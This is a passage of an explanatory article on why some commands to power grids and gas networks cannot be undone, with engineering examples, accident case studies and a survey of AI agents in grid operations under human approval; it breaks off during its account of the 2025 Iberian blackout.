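# Irreversible actions in automated infrastructure and the case for checking before execution

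## What makes an infrastructure action irreversible?

Power grids, water systems, pipelines and telecommunications networks run largely under automatic control. Software and people use sensor readings to decide what to change, then send *commands*, which are electronic instructions that change the state of equipment or software, for example by opening a switch or moving a valve. An operator can undo most mistaken commands with little loss by sending the opposite command, but some commands have outcomes that no later command can correct. An action is *irreversible* when nobody can undo its outcome, or acceptably compensate for it, within the time that matters.

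The electricity grid is the clearest example of the problem, because supply and demand must match from second to second and a wrong command takes effect at once.

### From measurement to equipment

A substation is nearing its limit on a hot afternoon. Meters measure voltage, current and the position of each switch, and send the readings to a control room. Some readings arrive late and some are wrong, so software fits them to a model of the network and calculates the system's most likely condition, called the *state estimate*. Other software compares this estimate with the limits of the equipment. It also tests the *N-1* rule, which requires a grid to withstand the loss of any single major component, by checking, for example, whether the failure of one transformer would overload its neighbour.

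If the substation fails the test, the operator can reduce the power flowing through it by changing the *dispatch*, the amount each generator, battery or controllable load is set to produce or consume. The operator can also switch some customers to a neighbouring substation. *Load shedding*, the deliberate disconnection of customers to keep supply and demand in balance, usually comes last.

If the operator chooses to switch, the plan becomes a written list of steps. Their order matters because opening one breaker (a switch that can interrupt a large current) before closing another may leave a whole district dark. A *pre-execution check* is a test that a proposed command must pass before equipment or software receives it. The *gate* is the component that enforces this test and withholds commands that fail. A check can be as simple as a colleague reading the list. Dispatchers in Shenzhen used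 to spend about 30 minutes reviewing each switching list, and a large AI model now does it in ten-odd seconds, according to 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026).

Before a command passes the check, it is only data, so a mistaken one can be deleted without affecting the breaker. Once it passes, it goes to the substation, where a stored-energy mechanism drives the breaker's contacts apart. A sensor then reports the new position, and the cycle starts again.

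### Reversing the command and reversing the outcome

An operator opens the wrong breaker at 14:00, notices, and closes it at 14:01. The control-room display shows the breaker back in position and the voltage normal. But the outage stopped the pumps and heaters at a plastics factory supplied through that breaker, and material began to set in the pipes. The batch has to be scrapped, and staff need until evening to clear the line, inspect it and heat it up again.

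The factory is invented, but the mechanism is ordinary and takes far less than a minute. A newspaper report from Hangzhou, *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026), describes summer voltage dips that people notice only as a flicker of the lights but that can stop precision equipment.

Closing the breaker reverses the command, but *restoration* means returning the affected system to its state before the action, and here that system includes the factory. Whether the action counts as reversed therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the utility counts only its own equipment, the event lasted one minute and had no lasting effect.

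In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort the actions of AI agents by their effect on the outside world. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. An action is reversible if another action can return the world exactly to its previous state. It is compensable if exact reversal is impossible but a later action can produce an acceptable state, as when someone cancels a ticket and pays a fee. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. The scheme comes from the "saga" in 1980s database theory, a long transaction split into steps, each with a compensating step in case a later one fails.

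Infrastructure needs a looser version, because physical systems almost never have exact inverses. The minute without power remains in the past whatever anyone does next. Three working definitions follow:

- An action is *restorable* if people can return the affected system to its earlier state, in the respects that matter to those who depend on it, before lasting harm sets in.
- It is *compensable* if they cannot, but a later action can offset the effect acceptably. This is *compensation*: the factory loses its batch and accepts payment.
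- It is *irreversible* if neither is possible in the time available.

Deciding what counts as "acceptably" takes judgement, and the party that caused the loss is badly placed to decide. The definitions also apply to outcomes, so a single command can fall under all three. The same one-minute power cut is restorable for a household that resets its clocks, compensable for the factory, and possibly irreversible for a patient whose breathing machine has no battery.

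### Why the class is not fixed

Time affects an action's class more than any other factor. Let *R* be the time from the action until restoration is complete, and *D* the time after which the harm is permanent. The outcome is restorable only if *R* < *D*. Even then, the interruption causes harm. If harm accrues at a rate *h*(*t*), the loss by the time of restoration is the integral of *h* from 0 to *R*. A hospital with 30 minutes of battery power is barely affected by a one-minute outage but is in grave trouble after two hours, even if the same command caused both outages. For an instrument that stops at a flicker, *D* is a fraction of a second, too short for any operator to reclose a breaker.

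*R* is usually much longer than the time a switch takes to move. It includes noticing the error, finding its cause, getting permission, sending a crew if the equipment needs one, and restarting whatever stopped. Some control tasks leave time for this. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, considers dispatch that an operator revises about every fifteen minutes through the day, and treats errors as partly correctable in the next cycle. The correction is only partial because a battery that discharged in error is still empty when the next plan starts.

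Reversibility also depends on who has the authority to restore service. The utility's operator may close the breaker, but only the factory's staff may restart the factory, and a neighbouring grid company may have to agree before a line between the two networks goes back into service. According to Zhang and colleagues, organisations set these limits in advance through dispatch jurisdictions, mandate documents and certification. Every consent that restoration requires adds to *R*. An action that engineers could undo in five minutes may be irreversible at three in the morning if the only person who can approve the reversal is an hour away.

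An action can also be irreversible because others have already responded to it. When the Shenzhen system predicts an overload, 科技日报 reports, it triggers a request to the city's "virtual power plants", companies that coordinate many small devices as if they were one power station. These companies then adjust car chargers, air conditioning and batteries. If the forecast turns out ten minutes later to be wrong, withdrawing the request does not put the charge back into the batteries. Contracts can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues treat a signed commitment to another party as impossible to withdraw, so it can only be audited afterwards.

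RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* gives some support to the premise that one operator's action changes the situation for the others. In thousands of simulations, the performance of the whole grid began to decline as more operators gained AI capabilities. Operators without AI struggled to understand and respond to the others' unexpected moves. The published summary does not describe any test of what happens when a command is withdrawn, so the finding bears on how far reactions spread but not on how hard they are to reverse.

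Whether an action is irreversible doesn't depend on the size of the loss. A technician who deletes the only copy of a relay's fault record has lost it for good, though this may only slow an investigation. A large power station that disconnects by mistake takes a city's worth of supply off the grid, but if reserves fill the gap and the station reconnects undamaged that evening, the grid is back to its earlier state, apart from the money spent on expensive replacement power. Anyone deciding which commands to check therefore has to estimate severity and permanence separately.

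### Who issues commands today

Conventional automation already issues most of the fast commands on a grid, and it comes in layers.

| Source of the command | What it does | Usual time scale | Where a check can sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Monitors current, voltage or frequency and opens a breaker when a reading crosses a preset threshold; some relays shed load when frequency falls | Fractions of a second | Engineers test the device and its settings beforehand |
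| Automatic generation control | Adjusts selected generators so that frequency and exchanges with neighbouring grids return to schedule | Seconds | Limits in the program; an operator can suspend it |
| Voltage control and battery scheduling | Adjusts equipment to hold voltage, and charges or discharges storage | Seconds to minutes | A person sets an allowed range and steps in when the system leaves it |
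| Dispatch software | Calculates the cheapest generator outputs that respect the limits of the network | Minutes | Checks inside the calculation; time for a person to review |
| Human operators | Order switching, approve outages, handle cases that the software cannot solve, and direct recovery after a blackout | Minutes to days | Written procedures, a colleague's review, computer studies |

A relay acts too quickly for anyone to examine each command, so engineers check its rule long before a fault triggers it. This works because the rule stays fixed, so the device that acts is the same one that passed the test. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about solvers and about learning systems whose parameters no longer change. People can review these systems before deployment, test them thoroughly and seal the version.

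Human operators do the work that is hard to handle this way. They choose which problem the software should solve, decide what to give up when no solution satisfies every limit, and turn the result into an ordered list of switching steps. Zhang and colleagues call this a loop of work that automation has never taken over. Researchers are now building AI agents to do it.

### AI agents at the end of 2026

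An *AI agent* is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It can have one of three roles on a grid: analysis, where it runs studies on a computer model of the network; advice, where it proposes an action on the live grid and a person decides; or direct execution, where its commands reach equipment without a person approving each one.

Most of the research concerns analysis. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) counts at least five agentic systems for power operations and planning, some of them purely advisory. The best known is probably *GridMind*, from Argonne National Laboratory, a United States government laboratory. It uses language models to coordinate a group of agents, including one that schedules generation and another that simulates hurricanes to see where equipment could fail.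 The numerical results come from established engineering software, which lowers the risk that the language model invents a figure. The researchers tested GridMind on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and report consistently correct results. They present it as a "co-pilot" that makes recommendations to operators.

A newer prototype, *AgentiGrid* (2026), adds simulation of the rapid swings that follow a disturbance. In 120 sessions with four language models, the agent issued the correct commands to its simulator every time and matched a human-designed reference study. The paper calls the task relatively simple and the system an early proof of concept. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how two researchers at the French transmission operator RTE connected agents to the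 company's simulation software. Their preliminary tests included networks of realistic size, but they have yet to run quantitative benchmarks. They want critical actions to require explicit human validation.

These results show that agents can operate engineering software, but they are weak evidence that agents can operate a grid. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* and judged that the evidence supports feasibility but not yet the robustness that deployment requires. Most tests omit corrupted measurements, outdated network maps, failing tools and cascades, in which each disconnection or overload causes the next. Even Grid-Agent, a research system that proposes remedies for overloads and voltage problems, tries them in an isolated environment before accepting them. The survey also found that in rare emergencies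 GAIA, an advisory model for dispatchers, could give correct advice too late or with too little urgency. The survey's proposals for the wider problem include separate permissions for advice, supervision and control of equipment.

AI systems now advise operators in working control rooms. When load in one Hangzhou district threatened to overload a substation in August 2026, the shift leader typed the problem into an AI system and received a plan for moving customers to other supply routes. 张 and colleagues quote him as saying that dispatchers issue orders based on such plans at least half an hour sooner than with manual study. In Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, a dispatch agent has been in trial operation since February 2026. 李 (2026), in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*, reports that every instruction must pass a safety check and receive human confirmation, and that the system logs the whole process. *Exploring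 AI to support smarter grid management*, from the California grid operator CAISO, describes a pilot for managing equipment outages in which the suggestions remain advisory. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from CAISO's supplier OATI, describes a system in production in which the operator also has final authority.

Two Chinese deployments are harder to classify because the reports leave unclear whether the AI executes changes itself. 央视新闻's *AI智能调度、数字预警 智慧电力“黑科技”赋能电网运行* (2026) describes an agent in Xiamen both as adjusting the local network's configuration in real time, which sounds like execution, and as assisting staff. The Shenzhen model contributes to "self-healing", the automatic switching that restores supply after a fault. Successful cases on 10-kilovolt equipment take 1.5 minutes on average. Conventional automation can also do this switching, and 科技日报 does not specify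 whether the model, an older control program or a dispatcher sends the final command.

The label "AI" adds to the confusion because it covers much more than language models. RAND notes that grid operators already use AI to isolate faults. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes AI-driven controls that adjusted commercial inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. The controls acted directly on real hardware, but in a laboratory with a simulated grid.

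None of these accounts confirms that an AI agent has authority to execute commands on a live grid. Zhang and colleagues, writing in August 2026, found that the few prototypes of a complete agent loop acted on simulators. Chinese industry insiders cited in 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026) expect people to keep making the key dispatch decisions for a considerable time. *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026) reports on a three-stage proposal from South China University of Technology that would go further, starting with specialised assistants and ending with agents executing coordinated dispatch under human supervision.

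A deployment with wider authority may exist without the public knowing. In October 2026 Connecticut's attorney general asked the state's utility regulator to investigate utilities' use of AI. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that his office knew utilities used AI, but that the extent was not public. A month earlier, New York's regulator had ordered utilities to report on their AI systems twice a year and file the first reports within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

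## Why can physical commands not simply be reversed?

By the time an operator sends the opposite command, a generator shaft may have cracked, thousands of cold heaters may be ready to start at the same time, a power station may have shut down for the day, or other companies' equipment may have reacted. Restoration can take from half an hour to three years, depending on which of these obstacles is involved.

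### Closing a breaker between two running systems

Before a breaker connects a running generator to the grid, the generator spins independently. Both sides produce alternating voltage, which rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second, but the generator's voltage may peak slightly before or after the grid's. Engineers express this offset as an angle, δ, where a full cycle is 360 degrees. To *synchronise* the two sides, an operator or an automatic device adjusts the generator's speed and voltage until the peaks coincide, and only then closes the breaker.

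If both sides have the same voltage *V*, the voltage across the open contacts is 2*V* sin(δ/2). This is zero when the peaks coincide, equals *V* at 60 degrees and reaches 2*V* at 180 degrees, where one side is at its peak while the other is at its lowest point. When the contacts close, that voltage drives a current through the generator, its transformer and the grid. Their combined opposition to the current is the impedance *X*. Nagpal, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*, estimate the largest current and the largest torque, or twisting force, on the generator as:

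- current ≈ 2*V* sin(δ/2) / *X*
- torque ≈ (*V*² / *X*) × [sin δ + 2 sin(δ/2)]

The sin δ term is a steady pull that draws the rotor into line with the grid. The other is a pull that alternates at the grid's frequency. At 180 degrees the current is greatest, but the steady pull vanishes because the rotor is equally far from alignment in both directions. The torque therefore peaks earlier, at 120 degrees.

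The table gives an example from IEEE PSRC's *Practices for Generator Synchronizing Systems* (2024), a guide by an engineering working group. Current and torque are multiples of the generator's rated values, and *X* is 0.25 on the same scale.

| Angle δ | Voltage across the contacts | Current | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 *V* | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 30° | 0.52 *V* | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 60° | 1.00 *V* | 4.0 | 7.5 |
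| 90° | 1.41 *V* | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| 120° | 1.73 *V* | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| 180° | 2.00 *V* | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Industry standards specify a closing angle of no more than 10 degrees. Manufacturers also brace the windings for a short circuit at the generator's terminals, but a badly timed closing can be more severe. In another of the working group's examples, a closing at 180 degrees produces six times the rated current, compared with five times for a short circuit.

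A physical command can cause damage before anyone has time to reverse it. Energy Central's *Catastrophic Generation Event Analysis* describes a breaker that closed out of phase and stayed closed for only six cycles, about a tenth of a second. This still damaged the inside of the transformer beside the generator, which led to later faults. IEEE PSRC reports that a similar mistake in December 2020 damaged the rotor of a large steam generator, which was out of service for 98 days at a cost of about $16 million.

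Some machines survive, but their owners may not know how badly they were damaged. In December 2021 BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, twice connected a hydroelectric generator 180 degrees out of phase with the grid without realising it. During refurbishment an installer had wired a small measuring transformer backwards, so the instruments showed perfect alignment when the two sides were exactly opposed. The first connection also tripped a neighbouring generator that was producing about 385 MW. The crew blamed the trip on a configuration error they found in that generator's controls, and the rough connection on a slight error in the breaker's timing.

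Four days later the crew closed the breaker by hand to get a gentler connection, and timed it perfectly according to the faulty instrument. The current reached about five times the rated value, with a momentary peak of 232,000 amperes, yet no protective relay tripped. They ran a 30-hour test on the new transformer before they began to suspect the connection. Extensive diagnostic tests found no damage, but Nagpal and colleagues could not quantify how much of the equipment's working life the two events had used up. Fatigue accumulates in a shaft, so a later, milder shock may break it.

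Reopening the breaker at once is also dangerous. An alternating-current breaker extinguishes the arc between its contacts when the current passes through zero, which normally happens twice per cycle. After a badly timed closing, the current can contain a large one-directional component that keeps it away from zero for several cycles. The breaker may then fail violently. The risk is greater at intermediate angles than at 180 degrees. BC Hydro had seen five fairly new 500-kilovolt breakers fail within ten years while interrupting currents of this general kind, and it rejected automatic reopening of such breakers as unsafe.

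### Overheating and the wait for a transformer

Heat causes damage more slowly. An operator who moves customers from one substation to another may overload the second substation's transformer. The heat produced in a winding rises with the square of the current, so a 30 per cent overload produces 69 per cent more heat. A large transformer takes hours to warm through, so an operator who reverses the switching early does little harm. A long overload makes the paper insulation around the windings brittle, and the paper stays brittle after the transformer cools. If the insulation fails, the winding can short-circuit.

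Once a large battery gets hot enough, stopping the current no longer helps, because chemical reactions in its cells release more heat and set off the same reactions in neighbouring cells. This process, called thermal runaway, destroyed a 300 MW storage facility during routine testing in January 2025, according to Utility Dive, which cites the 2026 *State of Reliability* report from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the body that sets reliability rules for the continent's main grids. NERC added that the permanent, unplanned loss of any other kind of plant is "exceedingly rare". So most commands that stress equipment don't destroy it, but the damage from the few that do can take years to repair.

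Large transformers, for example, are hard to replace if a command damages them. Utilities order an average of about 1.3 units per design, according to slides from the US Department of Energy (Pereira, 2026), and the largest weigh around 400 tons, so a utility can't count on borrowing a neighbour's spare. Few American factories make them. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report from an infrastructure council that advises the US president, found waits of two to four years for a new one, compared with months as recently as 2020.

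Since then, the wait has not shortened for the transformers that raise a generator's voltage for transmission. A survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, found an average wait of 144 weeks for these units and 128 weeks for other power transformers. By the first quarter of 2026, the wait for the generator units had passed 160 weeks, according to ColoradoBiz. These figures apply to new orders, so a utility with a suitable spare needs only the time to move and install it. Without a spare, the restoration time *R* could exceed three years for a command that lasted a tenth of a second.

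### Restoring a feeder that has gone cold

On a winter afternoon, an operator disconnects the wrong feeder, a line that supplies a few thousand homes, and discovers the mistake two hours later. Nothing has broken, and the opposite command is to close the feeder's breaker, but the load on the feeder has changed since it was disconnected.

Before the outage the area drew 10 MW. Thermostats switch heaters on and off at different times, so if each heater runs for 20 minutes in the hour, about a third are on at any moment. After two hours without power every house is cold, so nearly all the heaters come on together when supply returns and stay on until the houses are warm. Pumps, fridges and other motors add a brief surge, because a motor draws several times its normal current while it gets up to speed. Engineers call the combined effect *cold load pickup*.

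Suppose the feeder returns at 20 MW and its equipment can carry 15 MW. If the operator simply closes the breaker, a protective relay will detect the overload and open it again. The operator has to divide the feeder with switches along its length and restore it in parts. Four equal sections would each draw 2.5 MW normally and 5 MW on their return. If a section takes half an hour to settle, the sequence could run as follows:

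| Minutes after restoration begins | Command | Load already settled | Load returning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Connect sections 1 and 2 | 0 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| 30 | Connect section 3 | 5 MW | 5 MW | 10 MW |
| 60 | Connect section 4 | 7.5 MW | 5 MW | 12.5 MW |
| 90 | None | 10 MW | 0 MW | 10 MW |

The load peaks when the last section connects. For *n* equal sections, a normal load *P* and a returning load of *k* times normal, the peak is *P* + (*k* − 1)*P*/*n*. Two sections would give exactly 15 MW here and leave no margin, while four give 12.5 MW. More sections reduce the peak, but each adds a wait, and they are only available if the utility has installed the switches. In this example, the customers on section 4 lose power for three hours because of a mistake that the operator noticed after two.

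If the operator had noticed within a minute, the houses would barely have cooled, and the operator could have restored power to the whole feeder at once. The same command fails later, so a control program that stores "close the breaker" as the undo step for "open the breaker" is correct only for a short time.

### Restarting power stations and dead grids

A *trip* command disconnects a power station in a fraction of a second and stops its turbine, usually to protect the machinery. A hydroelectric unit can often return within minutes, since it mainly needs water flowing through the turbine again. A large steam unit takes longer because its thick metal parts must heat evenly. If steam enters too quickly, the rotor and its casing expand at different rates and may touch, or the metal may crack. Restarting takes a few hours while the unit is still hot and much longer once it has cooled. In a nuclear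 reactor, by-products that build up after shutdown can absorb enough neutrons to delay a restart by a day or more.

The restart may also fail. According to Utility Dive, NERC found that most large coal units in its area are over 40 years old, and that neither they nor large combined-cycle gas plants were built to start and stop regularly. NERC expects regular starts and stops to make failures more likely over time. Its measure of how often breakdowns made conventional plants unavailable reached 9.2 per cent in 2025, having rarely exceeded 8 per cent in the past. An operator who trips an old unit unnecessarily can't assume it will be running again for the evening peak.

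Restarting becomes much harder when the whole grid has lost power. A steam station needs electricity, normally from the grid, to run its pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any. Operators must begin with a *black start*, using units that can start without outside power, such as some hydroelectric stations and gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. They energise a line from one of these units to a larger station, which can then run its pumps and begin to heat up. Meanwhile, they connect customers in small blocks to give the few generators in service a steady load. A neighbouring grid can supply the first power instead if it is still running and the connecting lines are intact. Operators in Spain and Portugal had to rebuild their system after the blackout of April 2025.

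Cold load pickup makes restoring power delicate. If a restarted area has only 100 MW of generation and the operator connects a feeder that draws 20 MW instead of the expected 10 MW, the feeder takes up a fifth of the area's capacity in one step. The generators slow down, and if they slow too far, their protection disconnects them and the area goes dark again. Too little load is also a problem, because it raises the voltage at the far end of a long line. Once several areas are running, operators have to join them through breakers with independent generators on both sides. Closing one of these breakers at the wrong moment could damage machines that the recovery depends on.

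Operators also have limited time to restore the grid, because substations rely on batteries to operate their breakers and communicate with the control room while the grid is down. If recovery takes so long that the batteries run out, someone has to drive to the site, which slows the remaining steps.

### Service that cannot arrive late

Load shedding can cause a permanent loss without damaging the grid, as with the plastics factory's scrapped batch. A hospital's own generators, if they start, cover its most urgent equipment, but restoring power in the evening does not help a patient who needed a scan that afternoon. An aluminium smelter needs current to keep its metal molten. After several hours without power, the metal begins to solidify in the cells, and workers may have to break it out and rebuild the linings before production can resume.

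This problem is especially slow to fix in gas networks. Closing or reopening a valve on a gas main takes seconds, but if the pressure falls far enough while the valve is closed, the flames in boilers, cookers and water heaters go out. Many appliances then shut off their own gas, but some old or faulty ones don't, so reopening the valve could send unburned gas into kitchens and cellars, where a spark could ignite it.

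Gas company workers first have to shut off every property, because one open appliance can cause an explosion. They then clear any air from the pipes, restore the pressure, and return to each property to check and relight the appliances. Two 15-minute visits to each of 10,000 homes take 5,000 working hours. A team of 200 technicians working ten hours a day would need two and a half days, not counting travel or homes where nobody answers. Software that recorded only the valve's earlier position would leave out all of this work.

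Too much gas pressure can be worse than too little, as in the 2018 Merrimack Valley explosions in Massachusetts. Gas and electricity networks also depend on one another. Some gas pipelines use electric compressors to maintain pressure, so an operator who disconnects the wrong electrical feeder may cause a gas shortage that outlasts the power cut.

### When customers' equipment reacts

Restoration can also depend on equipment that the operator does not control. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as those caused by lightning, so utilities install controls that automatically reclose a breaker shortly after it opens. If the fault has cleared, the power stays on; otherwise, the breaker opens again and the control recloses it a few seconds later.

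NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line on the evening of 10 July 2024, leaving a permanent fault. The reclosing controls at the two ends of the line kept reconnecting the faulted line, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. The utility's protection cleared each one correctly within 42 to 66 milliseconds. During each short circuit, the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

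Data centres in the area switched to their backup supplies, which took about 1,500 MW of load off the grid without any utility device disconnecting it. The review does not name the place, but NERC's chief engineer said it was in Northern Virginia, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the load was spread over about 60 connection points of 2 to 85 MW each. The loss was so large because many sites reacted to the same voltage dips in the same minute.

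Each data centre's equipment determined whether its load came back automatically. Many sites run their computers on batteries during a dip and return to the grid automatically within moments. Others use a heavy flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch these sites back by hand. Some sites also had a control that counted disturbances and typically moved the site to backup power after three dips within a minute, keeping it there until someone reconnected it manually.

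The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected with it and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to this interaction between the reclosing controls and the counters. Both worked as designed, but neither design accounted for the other. The grid operator could disconnect the faulty line but had no command to reconnect the data centres.

Losing customers suddenly is a problem for a grid because its generators are still producing power for them. NERC compares the event to a large nuclear plant starting up at full power without warning. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and voltage reached 7 per cent above normal, though neither was dangerous. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, devices that help keep it up. The data centres reconnected without significant trouble, but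 NERC warns that a large load returning in an uncontrolled way could upset the balance between supply and demand again. It recommends that grid operators agree in advance with large customers how fast those customers may reconnect.

Similar events followed in 2025, when two reductions in load by data centres exceeded 1,000 MW and many more exceeded 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association's report on NERC's 2026 *State of Reliability*. Utility Dive reports that one in February involved 1,800 MW after a transmission fault, and another that month involved 428 MW. An earlier NERC alert described multiple events above 1,000 MW, most of them in 2024 or 2025.

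The largest such loss of load so far on the network run by PJM, which coordinates the grid across much of the eastern United States, came on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the loss at about 3,800 MW. A wire on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia pulled free from an overheated joint, and the reclosing controls again reconnected the fault several times. A preliminary timeline from the local utility, Dominion, shows 2,970 MW of load leaving the grid within half a minute of the first fault and another 1,099 MW about a minute later. These add up to 4,069 MW, more than Wharton's figure, so the split is approximate.

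PJM attributes the later loss to the earlier one, which raised the voltage enough to make more data centres disconnect. The later loss also came ten seconds after the line's final failed reclosing, so the timing does not rule out the reclosing as a contributing cause. Frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, an increase about twice that of 2024. The imbalance between supply and demand returned to within its limit in nine of the 30 minutes that the rules allow, and PJM reports no significant effect on reliability. The customers themselves moved their load back within 30 minutes.

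By the definitions in the previous section, both events were restorable. The data centres had backup power, and their owners chose to return before anything failed. Restoration took half an hour in one case and several hours in the other, and the customers determined the timing. A grid operator can shorten that time only by setting conditions before a customer connects. Irish operators have proposed such a rule after four smaller events, the largest of 387 MW in May 2025. According to Utility Dive, a data centre could still switch to backup during a dip but would generally have to restore at least 90 per cent of its earlier demand within half a second of the voltage recovering. Regulators have not yet decided on the proposal. In North America, Wharton expects a reliability standard to include minimum requirements for riding through voltage dips in 2027.

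## How do automated actions turn errors into lasting losses?

An automatic device takes a reading, applies a rule to it and acts. The action can do harm if the reading is wrong, the rule doesn't suit the conditions, or the action shifts load onto equipment that can't carry it. Well-documented examples of these three causes are, respectively, the Merrimack Valley gas explosions of 2018, the Iberian blackout of 2025 and the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026.

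### Merrimack Valley: acting on a false measurement

Homes in the neighbouring Massachusetts communities of Lawrence, Andover and North Andover received gas from a low-pressure network that dated from the early 1900s. Fourteen regulator stations fed the street mains, reducing the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 0.5 psi, the pressure that household appliances use. The homes had no regulators of their own, so excess pressure in the mains went straight to boilers and cookers.

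A regulator is a valve that adjusts itself to hold the pressure in a main at a set level. A narrow pipe called the sensing line connects it to the main. The valve opens further while the pressure in the sensing line is below the set level and closes while it is above. Opening the valve normally raises that pressure, which stops the valve from opening further. But if the sensing line runs to a main that the valve no longer feeds, opening the valve has no effect on the pressure in the line. If that pressure is below the set level, the valve keeps opening until it is fully open.

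Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing a cast-iron gas main with a plastic one. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), explains that crews laid the plastic main in late 2016 but left the sensing lines of one station, at Winthrop Avenue, on the cast-iron main. This did no harm for nearly two years because gas could flow between the two mains, so the pressure in the cast-iron main was a good guide to the pressure in the plastic one. On 13 September 2018, a crew working half a mile from the station cut off the cast-iron main.

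| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 4:00 p.m. | The crew closes the valves on the pipe that links the two mains, then cuts the pipe |
| 3:57 p.m. | The monitoring system records a sudden rise in pressure |
| 4:04 p.m. | The first high-pressure alarm sounds in a control room in Columbus, Ohio |
| 4:06 p.m. | The controller phones the technician on call in Massachusetts |
| 4:11 p.m. | The Lawrence fire department receives its first notification |
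| 4:16 p.m. | The technician reports smoke and explosions in the distance |
| 4:30 p.m. | A technician at Winthrop Avenue hears gas rushing through the regulators and shuts them off |
| 5:19 p.m. | A gauge at a nearby home still shows 2.5 psi, about five times the normal pressure |
| 7:24 p.m. | Crews finish closing the valves that isolate the whole network |

The controller in Ohio could see the pressure but could not change it, because the monitoring system could not operate valves. Someone had to drive to the correct station out of 14, which took until 33 minutes after the first recorded rise in pressure. Houses were on fire within 14 minutes of that rise. The restoration time *R* was more than twice the deadline *D*, even counting only the regulators and none of the work that had to follow.

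An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in. Ambulances took 22 people to hospital. The fires and explosions damaged 131 structures and destroyed at least five homes. Officials asked more than 50,000 people to leave. Residents could return after three days, but the company had shut off gas to 10,894 customers and took three months, until 16 December, to restore service to most of them. About 2,300 families spent part of that time in hotels, apartments and trailers. The network that replaced the old one runs at high pressure and has a regulator at every home, so a fault in the main is unlikely to affect many customers at once.

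The "false measurement" came from instruments that were working correctly. The sensing lines accurately transmitted the falling pressure in the old main, but that reading no longer represented the pressure in the system the regulators were supplying. The backup failed for the same reason. Each station had two regulators in series, and the second should have taken over if the first stuck open. At Winthrop Avenue, both had sensing lines on the same abandoned main, so both opened. A second regulator protects against a broken valve, but not against a misleading reading that it shares with the first.

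People at the company knew of the danger. In 2015 its parent, NiSource, had issued a notice warning that if anyone broke or isolated a regulator's sensing line, the regulator would open, and the results could be catastrophic. The notice required a specialist to be involved in digging within 25 feet of a station, but the work on 13 September was over 2,000 feet away. A construction leader had mentioned moving the lines in a 2016 email, and an inspector later said under oath that they had discussed it. The NTSB found no work order for the move. Reviewers missed the omission in two formal reviews of the project, and the department that maintained the regulators signed neither review because its signature was optional.

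The crew also told a supervisor that they had checked the pressure across the low-pressure network before removing the link, and that it was normal. It would have been normal then, because gas from the live network still reached the sensing lines until the crew closed the valves. The crew needed to know how the network would behave after the next step, but they had checked only its current state.

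### The Iberian blackout: a rule that made its own trigger worse

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Grid operators control voltage largely through *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long transmission line absorbs reactive power when it carries a heavy current and supplies it when the current is light, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

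Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. This left little margin between the highest allowed voltage and the voltage at which power plants disconnect to avoid damage.

In the half-hour before the blackout, power and voltage swung back and forth twice, once mainly within Iberia and once across the continent. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports to France, connecting more lines within southern Spain and changing how a direct-current link to France operated. This worked, but it also left lines more lightly loaded, so voltage rose. When voltage dipped during the swings, operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had to reconnect these by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, and there was no time to connect the rest.

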